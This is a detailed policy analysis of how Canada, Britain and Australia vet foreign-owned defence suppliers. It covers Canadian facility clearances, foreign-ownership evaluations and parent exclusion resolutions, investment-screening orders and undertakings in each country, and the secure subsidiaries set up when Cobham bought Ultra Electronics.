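Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Contract Security Manual* (2020) sets out three kinds of clearance. "Protected" material is sensitive for reasons other than the national interest, such as personal records.

| Clearance | What it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Provisional | Sensitive material a company needs to prepare a bid | The bidding stage only |
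| Designated organisation screening | Protected A and B material | Up to two years |
| Facility security clearance (FSC) | CONFIDENTIAL, SECRET and TOP SECRET material | Up to one year |

None of these lets a company keep sensitive files at its own office. To do that, it needs a further approval called a document safeguarding capability, which covers one site for one contract. Inspectors check the site first, and they may have to approve it again for the next contract even if the secrecy level is the same.

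The program renews an FSC or a designated organisation screening only if the company still needs it because it has a contract with security requirements, takes part in an international programme that has them, or has bid for such work in the past year. The law firm Blake, Cassels & Graydon, in *New criteria to obtain and renew security clearances*, dates this narrower approach to May 2022. An FSC therefore comes up for renewal every year even if the company's ownership doesn't change, which gives officials a regular opportunity to look at who owns it.

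A foreign group must apply through a Canadian subsidiary. According to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *About organization security screening*, an applicant must be formed or incorporated in Canada and physically located there. Someone with authority to bind the subsidiary signs a security agreement with the government. Under the agreement, the subsidiary must follow the manual, admit inspectors at any time and pay its own security costs. The agreement also sets out the grounds on which the program can suspend or revoke the clearance.

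### The people officials screen

Before it grants an FSC, the program screens the company security officer and whichever "key senior officials" it selects. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Obtain a security screening for your organization* defines key senior officials as individual owners, plus any officers, directors, executives or partners with control or influence over the company. Screening for classified work examines a person's loyalty to Canada and requires ten years of verifiable history.

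The definition of these officials used to be narrower. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Industrial Security Manual*, which still applies to contracts dated before 12 August 2020, covered people who could harm the company's performance of classified contracts. The company drew up the list itself, though the department could challenge it. The 2020 manual covers people who can control or influence the company in general. *New Contract Security Manual for Sensitive Government of Canada Contracts*, a law firm's note on Mondaq, links this change to the department's broader treatment of these officials in recent years.

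The security officer must be a Canadian citizen, work in Canada and report to cleared Canadian officials in the company. The rules on organisation screening set no quota of Canadian directors. Canada instead relies on vetting the people who run the company but, like the British quota, vetting does not make a director independent of the owner.

### When officials evaluate ownership

Under the current manual, a company cannot get an FSC or a designated organisation screening if it has a direct, intermediate or ultimate owner from a country that is outside NATO or has no bilateral security agreement with Canada. Read literally, this requires the owner's country to have both NATO membership and an agreement, which would exclude every Australian owner. The department probably means that either is enough. The manual sets no minimum shareholding, so it is unclear how officials treat a listed company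 with a few small shareholders in an excluded country. This rule resembles the list of friendly countries that the British Defence Committee wanted ministers to adopt.

For other owners, the contract largely determines whether officials carry out a FOCI evaluation. An earlier wording of the manual, in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Chapter 3*, required one for access to classified NATO material, other classified foreign material, or classified communications-security material, which includes the codes and equipment that protect messages. The program could also order an evaluation in any other case. A foreign-owned company could therefore handle Canada's own secrets without an evaluation, but not an ally's.

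The current manual no longer lists these triggers. Contracts probably still prompt most evaluations, though, because a company that refuses to supply ownership information risks its clearance only "where the security requirements of the contract necessitate such information".

The *Industrial Security Manual* lists what officials examine:

- the chain of ownership up to the ultimate owner
- foreign directors and officers, and directors' ties to foreign interests
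- any foreign power, actual or potential, over who becomes a director and for how long
- the company's own holdings in foreign businesses
- foreign contracts and other agreements
- foreign debts and sources of income

This is close to what Australia asks companies to declare.

Under the earlier wording of *Chapter 3*, the result of an evaluation applied only to the contract that prompted it. The risk depends on what the government is buying as well as who owns the seller, so the same parent might pose little danger to a contract for ships' pumps but a serious one to a contract for encryption equipment. A result remained valid throughout the contract unless the company's ownership or structure changed. The current manual omits this explanation, though its approvals for storing files still apply to a single contract.

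FOCI alone does not disqualify a company. If officials are concerned, they discuss with the company and the purchasing department whether any measures would reduce the risk enough. If none would, the program can declare the company ineligible at its sole discretion. The manual does not list the possible measures. It describes only one, excluding the parent company, in its rules on storing files.

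### How a subsidiary excludes its parent

A subsidiary that stores classified material needs a parent that either holds an FSC at the same level or is formally excluded from the material. This rule applies whether the parent is Canadian or foreign, but not if the subsidiary's staff read classified files only on government premises.

A foreign parent cannot get its own FSC through the Canadian program. Canada can ask an allied government to clear a foreign company, but the manual mentions this for subcontractors and does not specify whether such a clearance would satisfy the rule on parents. Excluding the parent may therefore be simpler for a foreign group.

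The older manual sets out the procedure in three forms. On the first, the parent's secretary certifies a resolution by the parent's board. Under this resolution, as worded in Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Annex 3-D*, the parent and "its officers and directors, as such," will neither require nor have access to protected or classified material held by the subsidiary. It also gives the subsidiary full authority to act "completely independent" of the parent in matters related to safeguarding that material. In return, the parent does not need an FSC.

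The words "as such" matter because someone who sits on both boards can see a secret as a director of the subsidiary but not as a director of the parent.

The second form, the non-disclosure certificate (Annex 3-E), covers these people. In an archived French version, *Certificat de non-divulgation*, the signer declares that they hold a post in both companies and need a personal clearance so that the subsidiary can have access. They promise not to disclose the material to the parent or its agents, whatever their ties to it, and accept that the subsidiary could lose its access if they break this promise. The signer may also face prosecution, because Canada's Security of Information Act penalises people who pass classified information to someone not authorised to receive it.

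This is probably the weakest part of the arrangement. A director who has read a secret report on a sonar's faults cannot forget it when the parent's board discusses whether to invest in that sonar, and can vote based on the report without breaking the promise.

On the third form (Annex 3-F), the subsidiary's secretary records a resolution in which the subsidiary's board notes and confirms the exclusion. Canada's version of the parent's resolution matches the American *Resolution for Exclusion of Parent Organization* almost word for word, so the subsidiary's resolution probably follows its American namesake too, the *Subsidiary Board Resolution Noting Parents Exclusion and Resolution to Exclude Parent Organization*. In the American form, the subsidiary's board also declares that the parent's resolution will not harm the subsidiary's policies on safeguarding secrets or its work on classified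 contracts.

The exclusion takes effect only if the department decides there is a valid need for it and formally approves it. Under the current manual, a parent can still be either cleared or excluded, and the program may recommend exclusion in certain cases. The manual does not reproduce the three forms, and the department has archived the page for the first one, so outsiders cannot see what a parent must now sign.

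### New directors after a takeover

A takeover can bring in several new directors at once. If every new director needed a clearance before work could continue, the takeover might interrupt a contract for months. In 2016–17 the program finished only 54% of classified personnel screenings within its 75-day target.

The *Industrial Security Manual* therefore lets the department temporarily waive the screening of some key senior officials when the government urgently needs a company to have an FSC. The waiver can let the company receive classified tender documents, win a contract or continue its existing work after a takeover. The company must have procedures that keep these officials away from classified material. The department decides how many people to exclude and reviews an exclusion if the person's job changes. It does not normally exclude a president or chief executive.

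Under the current manual, the program can suspend or revoke a company's clearance if an official who has signed an "exclusion attestation" gains access to sensitive material. The practice of excluding officials has evidently survived, but the chapter on organisation screening no longer explains who qualifies or how long an exclusion can last.

An excluded director keeps a vote. The older rules let the director stay in the room while the board discusses budgets, staffing or a sale, as long as nobody reveals classified material.

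### What an excluded parent can still do

Suppose a Norwegian group buys a Halifax company that repairs naval sonar and stores SECRET drawings. The group's board passes the exclusion resolution and the department approves it. The table shows what the group could then do.

| Parent's action | Does the exclusion forbid it? | What the program can do |
|---|---|---|
| Read the SECRET drawings | Yes | Suspend or revoke the clearance |
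| Tell the subsidiary to relax its rules for storing them | Yes | Inspect the site and suspend the clearance |
| Replace the subsidiary's board | No | Screen the new directors |
| Cut the repair budget | No | Act only if security falls below the required standard |
| Close the workshop | No | End a clearance the company no longer needs |
| Sell the company | No | Evaluate the new owner and, if necessary, withdraw the clearance |

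The exclusion covers the first two actions but leaves commercial decisions to the parent. To keep the workshop open, ministers would need another tool, such as national security undertakings under the Investment Canada Act.

Funding for security is a harder case, because the resolution gives the subsidiary authority over how it protects the drawings but does not oblige the parent to pay for a new vault or more guards. The subsidiary could decide it needs both and be unable to afford them. The program could then suspend the clearance, which would protect the drawings but might stop the repairs.

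The group could also use a unanimous shareholder declaration to take over the directors' powers to manage the company. It would then make the commercial decisions on classified contracts it could not read in full. If it tried to take over security as well, it would contradict its own resolution.

Nothing in the resolution makes it permanent, so the parent's board could presumably repeal it. The subsidiary would then no longer meet the conditions for storing the drawings, but that would deter only an owner that still wants the defence work.

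### The 2018–19 evaluation

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Evaluation of the Contract Security Program* covers the program's work from April 2011 to March 2017, when the number of registered organisations rose from 11,807 to 20,808. The department's evaluators studied documents and finances, interviewed 19 people and surveyed senior officials and security officers at screened companies. They concluded that the program was safeguarding government information. It had carried out 453 investigations of non-compliance, only one of which led to the loss of a clearance. Program staff knew of five breaches, all of which they considered low risk.

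These figures provide little information about foreign owners. Most investigations found administrative lapses, such as companies advertising their clearances. The only revocation involved a company that had given work to an unregistered subcontractor.

The evaluators did, however, identify foreign ownership and the vetting of companies as risks that deserved more attention. A company whose ownership led to its suspension from the Controlled Goods Program, a separate Canadian scheme for firms that handle sensitive military goods, might still get a clearance for government contracts. The clearance process did not typically review a company's reliability as thoroughly as the Controlled Goods Program did. Program managers also told the evaluators that FOCI evaluations were not mandatory for most domestic contracts.

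The evaluators recommended a risk framework, including an approach to FOCI, to balance security against fast service. They warned that the program measured its performance mainly by speed, which could lead staff to neglect security.

Managers replied that they did not need the framework because processing times had improved so much. That was a reasonable answer to the complaints about delays, but it did not address the concern about owners. But they promised a review of how the program checks ownership, with recommendations for a risk-based check when companies register.

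### Later reforms and complaints about unpredictable remedies

The ownership rules have since become stricter. Besides the bar on owners from certain countries, the current manual extends the foreign-control rules to companies with a designated organisation screening. The earlier wording mentioned only those with an FSC. The manual also lists unresolved FOCI risks as grounds for suspension or revocation. It does not link these changes to the review that managers promised.

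A company normally has 30 days to answer a suspension letter and propose a remedy. Meanwhile, the department that placed the contract decides whether work continues. If the program then revokes the clearance, it must give its reasons and explain how the company can seek recourse. It also cancels the clearances of the company's staff and recommends that the government end the company's contracts.

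Companies still find the remedies hard to predict. The law firm Fasken, in *It Was Just a Simple Corporate Restructure*, calls FOCI "particularly vexing" because evaluations and remedial measures "may vary considerably between contractors". The firm adds that officials may object even to American owners.

The program judges case by case on the grounds that risk depends on the goods or services involved. That justifies treating pumps differently from encryption equipment, but not imposing different remedies on two companies with similar owners and contracts. Outsiders cannot tell how often that happens because the program does not publish its decisions. Fasken advises companies to consult the program before they restructure, because even a reorganisation done for tax reasons can change the level of foreign control. Losing a clearance automatically counts as a default on the contract.

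## The investment-screening powers behind takeover conditions

Takeover conditions rest on investment-screening law, so unlike the conditions of a security clearance, they can still bind an owner that no longer wants classified work.

### Undertakings under Britain's Enterprise Act

Until January 2022, British ministers screened takeovers for national security under merger law, the *Enterprise Act 2002*. A minister who saw a risk in a merger could issue an intervention notice, and the competition authority then reported on the deal. If the report confirmed a security concern, the minister could either accept undertakings from the buyer or order a longer investigation, which could end in a ban.

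The buyer had to offer these undertakings, because at that stage the minister could only accept or reject them. They had no standard end date and stayed in force until the minister released the buyer or agreed to new terms. Cobham gave such undertakings when it bought Ultra Electronics.

The penalties for breaking an undertaking used to be mild. Under the 2003 version of section 94 of the *Enterprise Act 2002*, the buyer was answerable to anyone a breach might affect, and a person who lost money could sue. Since January 2025, section 94AA has also let the Secretary of State fine a company that breaks its undertakings without a reasonable excuse. Under section 94AB, the fine can reach 5% of the group's worldwide turnover, with further daily fines until the company complies. Transitional rules govern how these fines apply to older cases.

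### Final orders under the 2021 Act

The *National Security and Investment Act 2021* replaced this bargaining with a power to impose conditions. It applies when someone gains control of a company, which can happen in several ways:

- The buyer's shares or votes rise above 25%, rise above 50%, or reach 75%.
- The buyer gains enough votes to pass or block any class of shareholder resolution.
- The buyer becomes able to influence the company's policy materially.

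The Act also covers purchases of assets, such as land, designs and source code. In 17 sensitive sectors, including defence, a buyer must notify the government before it gains control in either of the first two ways. A deal that needs approval but is completed without it is legally void. Scott (2026) points out in *Economic Security and the NSIA 2021* that these rules apply regardless of nationality, so a British buyer of a British radar maker must notify too.

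The Act gives the decision to the Secretary of State, a term that includes the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior minister in the Cabinet Office. Louise Haigh took over that post in July 2026, according to the law firm White & Case's *UK FDI* (2026). The minister can "call in" a deal for full review if they reasonably suspect a security risk. The review lasts up to 30 working days, and the minister can add another 45. Any further extension needs the buyer's agreement.

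The minister ends the review by either clearing the deal or making a final order. To make an order, the minister must be satisfied, on the balance of probabilities, that the deal creates a risk to national security, and must reasonably consider the order's terms necessary and proportionate. The buyer can argue against the terms, but the minister does not need its consent. An order can require people to do things or stop doing them, and can appoint someone to run or supervise part of the business.

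A final order lasts as long as its terms provide, unless the minister revokes it sooner. The minister must keep each order under review and can vary it. A company can ask for a change, but the minister need not consider the request unless circumstances have changed materially.

Breaking an order without a reasonable excuse is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. The minister can instead fine a business up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and can add daily fines. Company officers are also guilty if they consented to the breach or caused it by neglect. For this purpose, the Act treats anyone whose instructions the directors usually follow as a director. An executive at the parent company who told the British board to ignore an order could therefore be personally liable.

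An order under the Act can control what a person does outside the UK only if that person is a British national or resident, a British company or other body, or someone who carries on business in the UK. A foreign parent that merely holds shares in a British subsidiary might argue that it does not itself carry on business in the UK, so an order cannot control what it does abroad.

A buyer has little prospect of overturning an order on its merits. The courts have rejected two challenges, and in the second the judge said that ministers, not courts, have the expertise to evaluate security risks. *2:nil*, by the law firm Forsters, concludes that a challenge to the government's reasoning is unlikely to succeed, though one based on unfair procedure might do better.

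### What a defence order requires and what the public can see

In February 2025 the minister allowed ESCO Maritime Solutions, part of an American group, to buy Ultra PMES, a supplier to British defence programmes. According to the UK Government's *Acquisition of Ultra PMES Limited by ESCO Maritime Solutions Limited* (2025), the companies had to:

- carry out certain British defence work only in the UK, through ESCO Maritime Solutions
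- follow a government-approved plan for complying with American arms-export rules
- have security-cleared board members, a government non-executive director and a chief security officer
- set up a security subcommittee for matters of UK national security
- sell the capabilities that support British defence if the minister requires it "under certain circumstances"

The notice gives two reasons for the order. The new owner might cut back the work or move it abroad, and unauthorised people, including foreign nationals, might see sensitive information. The order therefore protects supply as well as secrets, which the 50% board quota barely does. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the order also binds the American parent, and that the forced-sale condition gives the government much more control over future ownership than the usual right in defence contracts to approve a new owner.

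Other orders have restricted the owner's place on the board more severely. According to the law firm Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026), the order in the Ligeance/Sichuan case removed the acquirer's and the target company's representatives from the board of the subsidiary that did the sensitive work, and required the companies to appoint a government observer to that board. An American special security agreement would have let the owner keep a minority of the seats.

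The public sees only a summary of each order. The UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022) explains that the government must publish notice of an order but need not publish the order itself. Section 29 of the *National Security and Investment Act 2021* requires the notice to name the people bound, describe the deal, and summarise the order and the reasons for it. Ministers can leave out anything that would harm commercial interests or national security. The ESCO notice does not disclose how many directors need clearances, what powers the government director has, or what would trigger a forced sale. Outsiders can therefore compare the types of condition in British orders but can rarely judge how strong they are.

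### Defence deals in the latest British figures

The government's latest annual report, published in July 2026, covers the year to March 2026. The table uses figures from two law firms' summaries, Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026* (2026). A deal can count towards more than one sector.

| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
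| Deals called in | 56 | 60 |
| Call-ins linked to defence | 36% | 47% |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |
| Final orders linked to defence | 9 | 1 |

Eight of the nine orders in 2025–26 let the deal proceed with conditions. The ninth blocked a joint venture that would have transferred graphene technology to a Chinese investor, according to the law firm Katten (2026).

Defence accounted for 58% of notifications and half of the deals that ministers called in and then cleared. Most defence buyers therefore went ahead without a final order, even after a full review. The fall from nine defence orders to one may mean little, because the numbers are small and depend on which companies are for sale. Some buyers may also have satisfied the Ministry of Defence in other ways, such as contract terms.

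Acquirers with British links received five of the nine orders and those with Chinese links received three, though these groups can overlap because some acquirers had links to more than one country. Ministers imposed no fines during the year. Officials identified 42 possible cases of buyers completing a deal without the required approval, and the government asked for assurances that it would not happen again. The maximum penalties are severe, but companies have little recent evidence of how readily ministers would impose them.

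### Australia's national security business test

Australia screens foreign investors under the Foreign Acquisitions and Takeovers Act 1975. The Treasurer decides, with advice from the Foreign Investment Review Board (FIRB). For defence suppliers, approval usually depends on whether the target is a "national security business". Lawyers at MinterEllison, Colla, Galloway and Smith (2026), in *Navigating FIRB rules for national security businesses*, group the criteria into four categories:

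- businesses that own or are responsible for critical infrastructure
- telecommunications carriers and some service providers
- makers and suppliers of critical goods or technology for military or intelligence use, and providers of critical services to defence and intelligence customers
- businesses with access to classified information, or to sensitive personal information about defence and intelligence staff

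A business needs to meet only one of these criteria, but it must operate at least partly in Australia. Under the Treasury's guidance, whether goods or services are critical depends on how vital they are to national security, how much harm their loss or misuse would cause, and whether buyers can easily find substitutes. A company meets the test for classified information if it can access material marked PROTECTED or above, even if it rarely does. The Adelaide radar repairer in the earlier example would qualify because it holds SECRET drawings, even if its repair work is ordinary.

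Foreign investors need approval to start a national security business, and generally need it to acquire 10% or more of one. They may also need approval for a smaller stake if it gives them influence over management or policy, according to *Defence Meets Venture Capital*, a Bird & Bird article published by Conventus Law. A venture capital fund with 5% of the shares and the right to appoint a director could therefore need approval, and so could a fund with only a board observer.

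The rules cause problems in hostile takeovers, where the bidder cannot question the target's managers. The Act covers only businesses whose national security status is public or can be discovered through reasonable enquiries. But Colla and colleagues explain that a target can defend itself against a bid by announcing that it is a national security business. The bidder must then make its offer conditional on FIRB approval, but takeover rules may not let it add that condition once the offer is public.

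The Treasurer can attach conditions to an approval, and these bind the investor. The Act sets no standard duration, so each condition lasts as long as its terms specify. Breaching a condition is an offence punishable by up to ten years in prison for an individual, and can also lead to civil penalties.

Australia's Treasurer has two powers over completed deals. The first, a call-in power, covers certain national security investments that did not require notification, and lasts for ten years after the investment. Investors can remove the risk of a call-in by notifying voluntarily. The second, a "last resort" power, allows the Treasurer to reopen an approved investment in exceptional circumstances, such as a material change in the investor's business, structure or activities. This can end in a forced sale. Approval is therefore less final in Australia than in Britain, where the minister can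 call in a deal only once unless someone gave false or misleading information.

In May 2026 the Treasury proposed a power to quickly change which sensitive investments require notification. Colla and colleagues think this power could extend screening to businesses on the edge of the defence sector.

### Canada's undertakings since 2024

Canada's Investment Canada Act contains two tests. The first is whether a very large acquisition would be of "net benefit" to the country. In 2026, the threshold for this test is C$2.179 billion in business value for most private buyers from countries that have a trade agreement with Canada. The second test is national security, which has no minimum value and covers minority stakes as well as takeovers. A buyer can give undertakings under both tests, but promises about jobs and investment do not resolve security concerns.

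Canada's Minister of Industry runs security reviews in consultation with the Minister of Public Safety. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Guidelines on the National Security Review of Investments* (2021), revised in March 2025, the Minister of Industry can clear the investment, accept undertakings that remove the risk, or refer the case to the federal Cabinet. The Minister of Public Safety must agree to any undertakings, but need only be consulted if the investment is cleared without them. Cabinet can approve the investment on conditions, block it, or order the investor to sell.

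During the review, the minister can order the investor to keep the Canadian business separate and to limit its own access to sensitive technology and data, according to *Investment Canada Act*, by the law firm Davies. Such orders matter when a deal has already closed, because the owner could otherwise copy the technology while officials were still deciding whether it should have it.

The express power to accept security undertakings dates from September 2024. In the 2024–25 financial year, undertakings resolved six of 16 security reviews, even though the power existed for only about half of it. Blakes' *Foreign Investment in Canada* (2026) gives the outcomes of all 76 reviews from April 2020 to March 2025:

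| Outcome | Reviews |
|---|---|
| No further action | 33 |
| Investor withdrew | 28 |
| Order to sell or wind up the business | 8 |
| Approved with undertakings | 6 |
| Blocked | 1 |

The reviews had more effect than the single ban suggests, since more than a third ended with the investor withdrawing. Some of those investors might have accepted conditions if the minister had been able to offer them. Six cases are too few to show whether undertakings have reduced withdrawals. The 2024–25 report was still the latest when Blakes published its guide in July 2026.

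Blakes lists several measures that affect the board and management:

- limits on the investor's power to appoint directors and senior officers
- Canadians on the board and on particular committees
- a Canadian security officer
- posts reserved for Canadian citizens

The government may also require the investor to ring-fence sensitive business lines, keep supplying critical goods, or pay for a government-approved compliance monitor. Blakes gives these as examples and does not count how often each appears. Strict confidentiality rules cover commercial information from the reviews, so outsiders generally know even less about an undertaking's terms than about a British order's.

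The guidelines do not specify how long undertakings last, so the investor and the minister agree on the duration. The minister can ask a court to enforce an undertaking, and the court can order compliance or a sale. It can also impose a penalty of up to C$25,000 a day, which Parliament raised from C$10,000 in 2024. For a large defence group, this is small compared with Britain's maximum of 5% of turnover, so the threat of a forced sale probably does more to secure compliance.

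### Canada's pre-closing rule

Canadian ministers often review a deal after it has closed. Unless the net benefit test applies, an investor that takes control of a business can wait until 30 days after completion to notify the government. Most do wait, according to Blakes. By then the investor may already have seen the information that officials wanted to protect, and a forced sale cannot undo that.

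Parliament adopted a remedy in early 2024, but it was not yet in force in July 2026. Under the new rule, an investor in a prescribed sensitive sector will have to notify the government before closing and then wait for an initial review, which Blakes expects to last 45 days. The government has not published the final list of sectors. Blakes expects the list to include defence supply chains and the rule to take effect in 2026 or early 2027.

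The rule will also cover some minority investments, such as one that would let the investor see important unpublished technical information and appoint a director. Investors can currently complete such purchases without notifying anyone, although the minister can still review them.

### Owners already in place

Screening normally requires a transaction, so it may never reach long-standing owners such as Thales and Leonardo. Both owned defence businesses in Britain long before November 2020, and the 2021 Act does not apply to anything that happened before then.

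Some powers do reach completed deals, within limits.

| Power | Completed deals it can reach | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| British call-in | Deals since 12 November 2020 that ministers have not already reviewed | Six months after the minister learns of the deal, and normally five years after completion |
| Australian call-in | Certain national security investments that the investor did not notify | Ten years after the investment |
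| Australian last-resort review | Investments the Treasurer has approved, in exceptional circumstances | No fixed limit |
| Canadian review after a filing | Investments the investor has notified | The government must start within 45 days of a complete filing |
| Canadian review without a filing | Minority and other investments that need no notification | Five years after completion |

Britain's five-year limit does not apply if the buyer skipped a mandatory notification. Such cases have led to conditions, and two of the nine final orders in 2025–26 followed applications to validate a deal retrospectively. Australia's two powers date from January 2021 and do not cover earlier investments. None of the powers in the table therefore applies to an owner that arrived in the 1990s, unless it makes a new acquisition.

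Once an owner is subject to a final order, ministers can vary the order without waiting for another deal. In 2025–26 they varied three orders and revoked two. The Act provides no comparable supervision of an owner whose deal was cleared unconditionally. A modest condition may therefore be worth imposing even on a trusted buyer, though the minister would still have to show that the deal creates a risk.

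An existing owner can also trigger screening by raising its stake or reorganising. In Britain, an owner that goes from 40% to 60% crosses a screening threshold. In Australia, moving a national security business within the same corporate group may require fresh approval. Britain plans to exempt some internal reorganisations from mandatory notification, which will spare companies paperwork but give officials fewer occasions to re-examine an owner.

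The powers apply less clearly when a company moves technology abroad. Under the British Act, a person gains control of an asset by acquiring a right to it that allows greater use or control than before. If a foreign parent bought its British subsidiary's radar designs, ministers might be able to call in the transfer. The parent could argue that it already controlled the designs through the subsidiary's board.

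### Australia's proposal for conditions without a takeover

In 2026 the Australian government proposed a power that would not depend on a transaction, in a consultation paper on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018. The paper, the Department of Home Affairs' *Proposed amendments to the Ministerial Directions Powers* (2026), argues that some risks appear or grow after an acquisition, for example when a foreign country changes its laws or an owner appoints new directors. The Treasurer sets conditions when approving the deal, so they may not cover these later risks.

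The Minister for Home Affairs can already direct an infrastructure company to do or stop doing something, but only after the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation has issued an adverse assessment of it. The minister must also be satisfied that no other regulatory system could deal with the risk. The department says these requirements cause delay and invite litigation. It proposes replacing the adverse assessment with tailored advice from the same agency, and requiring the minister only to consider whether other regulators could act more effectively.

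A separate power would let the minister impose continuing conditions on a company whose ownership, control or governance creates a material risk to national security. The paper's examples include:

- a minimum number of independent, security-cleared Australian directors
- bans on some directors voting on decisions that affect security, including some financial decisions
- an independent committee to oversee security risks
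- separation of critical systems and data from the parent company's networks
- a duty to report board resolutions that materially affect security

These resemble the American arrangements more closely than anything in Australia's published rules for defence suppliers does. Under a voting ban, an owner could keep its directors but lose their votes on a particular decision. The paper illustrates the need for such conditions with a foreign investment fund whose observer on a cloud company's board receives documents describing the company's security weaknesses. The company's cyber defences would not stop this leak, because the observer has a contractual right to the documents.

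The minister would first have to negotiate in good faith and be satisfied that the conditions were reasonably necessary. A review would follow within 12 months, and then at least every 24 months. Companies could challenge the conditions in court, but the government would not publish them. The maximum penalty for disobeying a direction would rise from 250 to 2,000 penalty units, the standard measure for fines in Australian federal law.

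The power could reach some defence suppliers. Colla and colleagues note that the 2018 Act covers "critical defence industry assets", which include goods and services supplied to the defence department under a contract for a critical capability. A foreign owner that bought such a supplier decades ago could face new board conditions without buying or selling a share, but only if there were a risk to the asset's operation, availability, integrity or security. That wording might cover a plan to close a vital repair yard. However, the paper's examples mostly involve espionage, sabotage and coercion, and it does not discuss an owner that wants to leave because the business loses money.

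## The secure subsidiaries created when Cobham bought Ultra Electronics

British ministers publish only a summary of a final order, but under the older merger law they published the text of undertakings. They did this in July 2022, when the defence group Cobham was buying another British defence company, Ultra Electronics. Some appendices are secret, including the list of sensitive contracts, but the main text is detailed enough for a reader to work out who would win a disputed vote.

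### From the bid to the undertakings

Cobham already belonged to the American private equity firm Advent when it agreed in August 2021 to buy Ultra, whose products include sonar, radios and encryption equipment. Selinger's *UK government approves Cobham's takeover of Ultra Electronics* gives the price as £2.6 billion. Two days after the announcement, the Business Secretary, Kwasi Kwarteng, intervened on national security grounds. His letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, *Proposed Takeover of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc by Cobham Ultra Acquisitions Limited* (2021), also reported an order that barred Ultra from giving Cobham any details of its work for the British government. A bidder would normally want such details before completing a purchase, and no later remedy could undo their disclosure.

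The competition authority reported in January 2022, and the Ministry of Defence advised separately. The UK government's *Notice of Proposed Undertakings Offered by the Parties* (2022) lists three risks:

- Critical services and equipment could stop working properly, or Cobham could sell them or move them abroad.
- Supplies that support strategic capabilities could become less secure.
- Unauthorised people could gain access to classified material or unique intellectual property.

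The first two risks concern supply, which a security clearance does little to protect.

Kwarteng published draft undertakings on 23 June 2022 and took comments until 3 July. He received two responses and accepted the undertakings on 6 July with two small changes, which the UK government's *Notice of Acceptance of Undertakings* describes. The draft had required everyone working on the sensitive contracts to hold Developed Vetting, the highest standard level of British vetting. Some of Ultra's existing staff held a lower clearance, so the accepted version lets departments set the level. The second change extended a three-month grace period for transferring overlooked sensitive assets to cover contracts as well. The takeover closed on 1 August.

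### What moved into the SecureCos

Apart from those two changes, the terms match the June draft, the UK government's *Enterprise Act 2002 Undertakings*. Within three months of the takeover, Ultra had to transfer its sensitive contracts, and everything it needed to perform them, to one or more SecureCos, which had to be British companies that Ultra wholly owned. The transfer covered equipment, leases, intellectual property, staff, supply contracts and records.

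The UK government's *Update on the proposed acquisition of Ultra Electronics Holdings plc* describes two planned SecureCos. The undertakings list a sensitive site at Rugeley in Ultra's maritime business and others at Greenford, Gloucester and Farnborough in its cyber business, so presumably each business got its own SecureCo.

The deadline could slip if a customer or supplier had not yet agreed to a transfer. In the meantime, a committee of Ultra's board controlled the sensitive work under almost the same rules as a SecureCo board. The vetting rules did not apply in full for the first 12 months, when each of these boards needed only one member with the right clearance.

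Some assets served both secret and ordinary work. For example, a SecureCo might own a test rig that engineers elsewhere in Ultra also needed. Cobham could later give the SecureCo its own rig and take back the shared one, as long as the SecureCo's board reasonably believed that the swap would not cause the SecureCo to breach a sensitive contract.

A wider set of promises covers the rest of Ultra's British defence work. Ultra needs written approval to move this work abroad or to give Advent sensitive government information. It must keep providing each listed service as long as that service remains in operation, provided the department still wants it and negotiates reasonably. Ultra's main board must also meet the 50% rule for cleared suppliers.

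### Who sits on a SecureCo's board

Every SecureCo director must be a British citizen who lives in the UK. The other rules differ for three groups of directors. The table shows how they apply to a board of seven.

| Directors | Seats | Extra requirements | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside directors | At least four, including the chair | British from birth with no second nationality; Developed Vetting; no earlier commercial ties to Cobham or Advent | The undertakings do not specify |
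| Government director | One | None stated | A government department |
| Inside directors | Up to two | None | Cobham |

This is much stricter than the 50% rule for ordinary cleared suppliers. Like an American special security agreement, it leaves the owner a minority of the board seats, but the DCSA's guide to the American arrangements does not mention a government director.

The undertakings do not specify who appoints the outside directors. The most likely place for a rule on this is each SecureCo's articles of association, which the government had to approve. If the articles have no such rule, ordinary company law leaves the choice to the SecureCo's only shareholder, Ultra, and so to Cobham, which owns Ultra.

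The government can in effect reject Cobham's candidates for director by refusing them Developed Vetting. Departments can also demand the removal of a newly appointed director who has clearance and access to sensitive material, if they ask within a reasonable time. If an outside director loses their vetting, the SecureCo must end the appointment.

The government has less power to keep an outside director whom Cobham wants to remove. The undertakings do not expressly stop the shareholder from dismissing an outside director by ordinary resolution and appointing another qualified person. An outside director who wanted to keep the post might therefore hesitate to oppose Cobham. The articles could prevent this, for example by giving the government a say in dismissals.

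It is also hard for outsiders to check whether directors are independent. Endole lists five directors of Ultra Cyber, which is apparently the SecureCo for the cyber business. All are British and live in the UK. One is a civil servant, presumably the government director, another is an investor, and a third is the company's president. A fourth is Nick Hine. Ultra I&C's *Ultra Intelligence & Communications names former UK cyber official Juliette Wilcox CMG* (2024) calls him the chairman of the SecureCo board. A board of five needs three outside directors, but this one had at most two unless the president or the investor counted. Either might have, because the definition excludes people with earlier commercial ties to the owner but does not expressly exclude the SecureCo's own executives.

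### What the government director does

A department can replace the government director at any time by notifying the SecureCo. The UK government text names the Ministry of Defence as one of these departments and blanks out the name of another.

The director must tell the departments anything about the sensitive contracts or assets that could matter to national security, or that might otherwise interest or concern the departments. The director must report it as soon as reasonably practicable and within two business days, and must also meet officials as often as they ask.

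Directors must normally keep their company's information confidential, but the government director may give officials any papers about the sensitive work, including commercial information and designs, unless the law forbids it. If the managing director circulated a plan to cut the number of sonar engineers, the government director could send it to officials the same day.

The departments are also the SecureCo's customers, and a negotiator with this access could find out the lowest price the company would accept. Officials who negotiate or take decisions on the SecureCo's contracts therefore must not see what the government director passes on, unless an inside director agrees in writing. The drawback is that officials who learn the SecureCo is running short of engineers may be unable to warn colleagues who are about to award it another contract.

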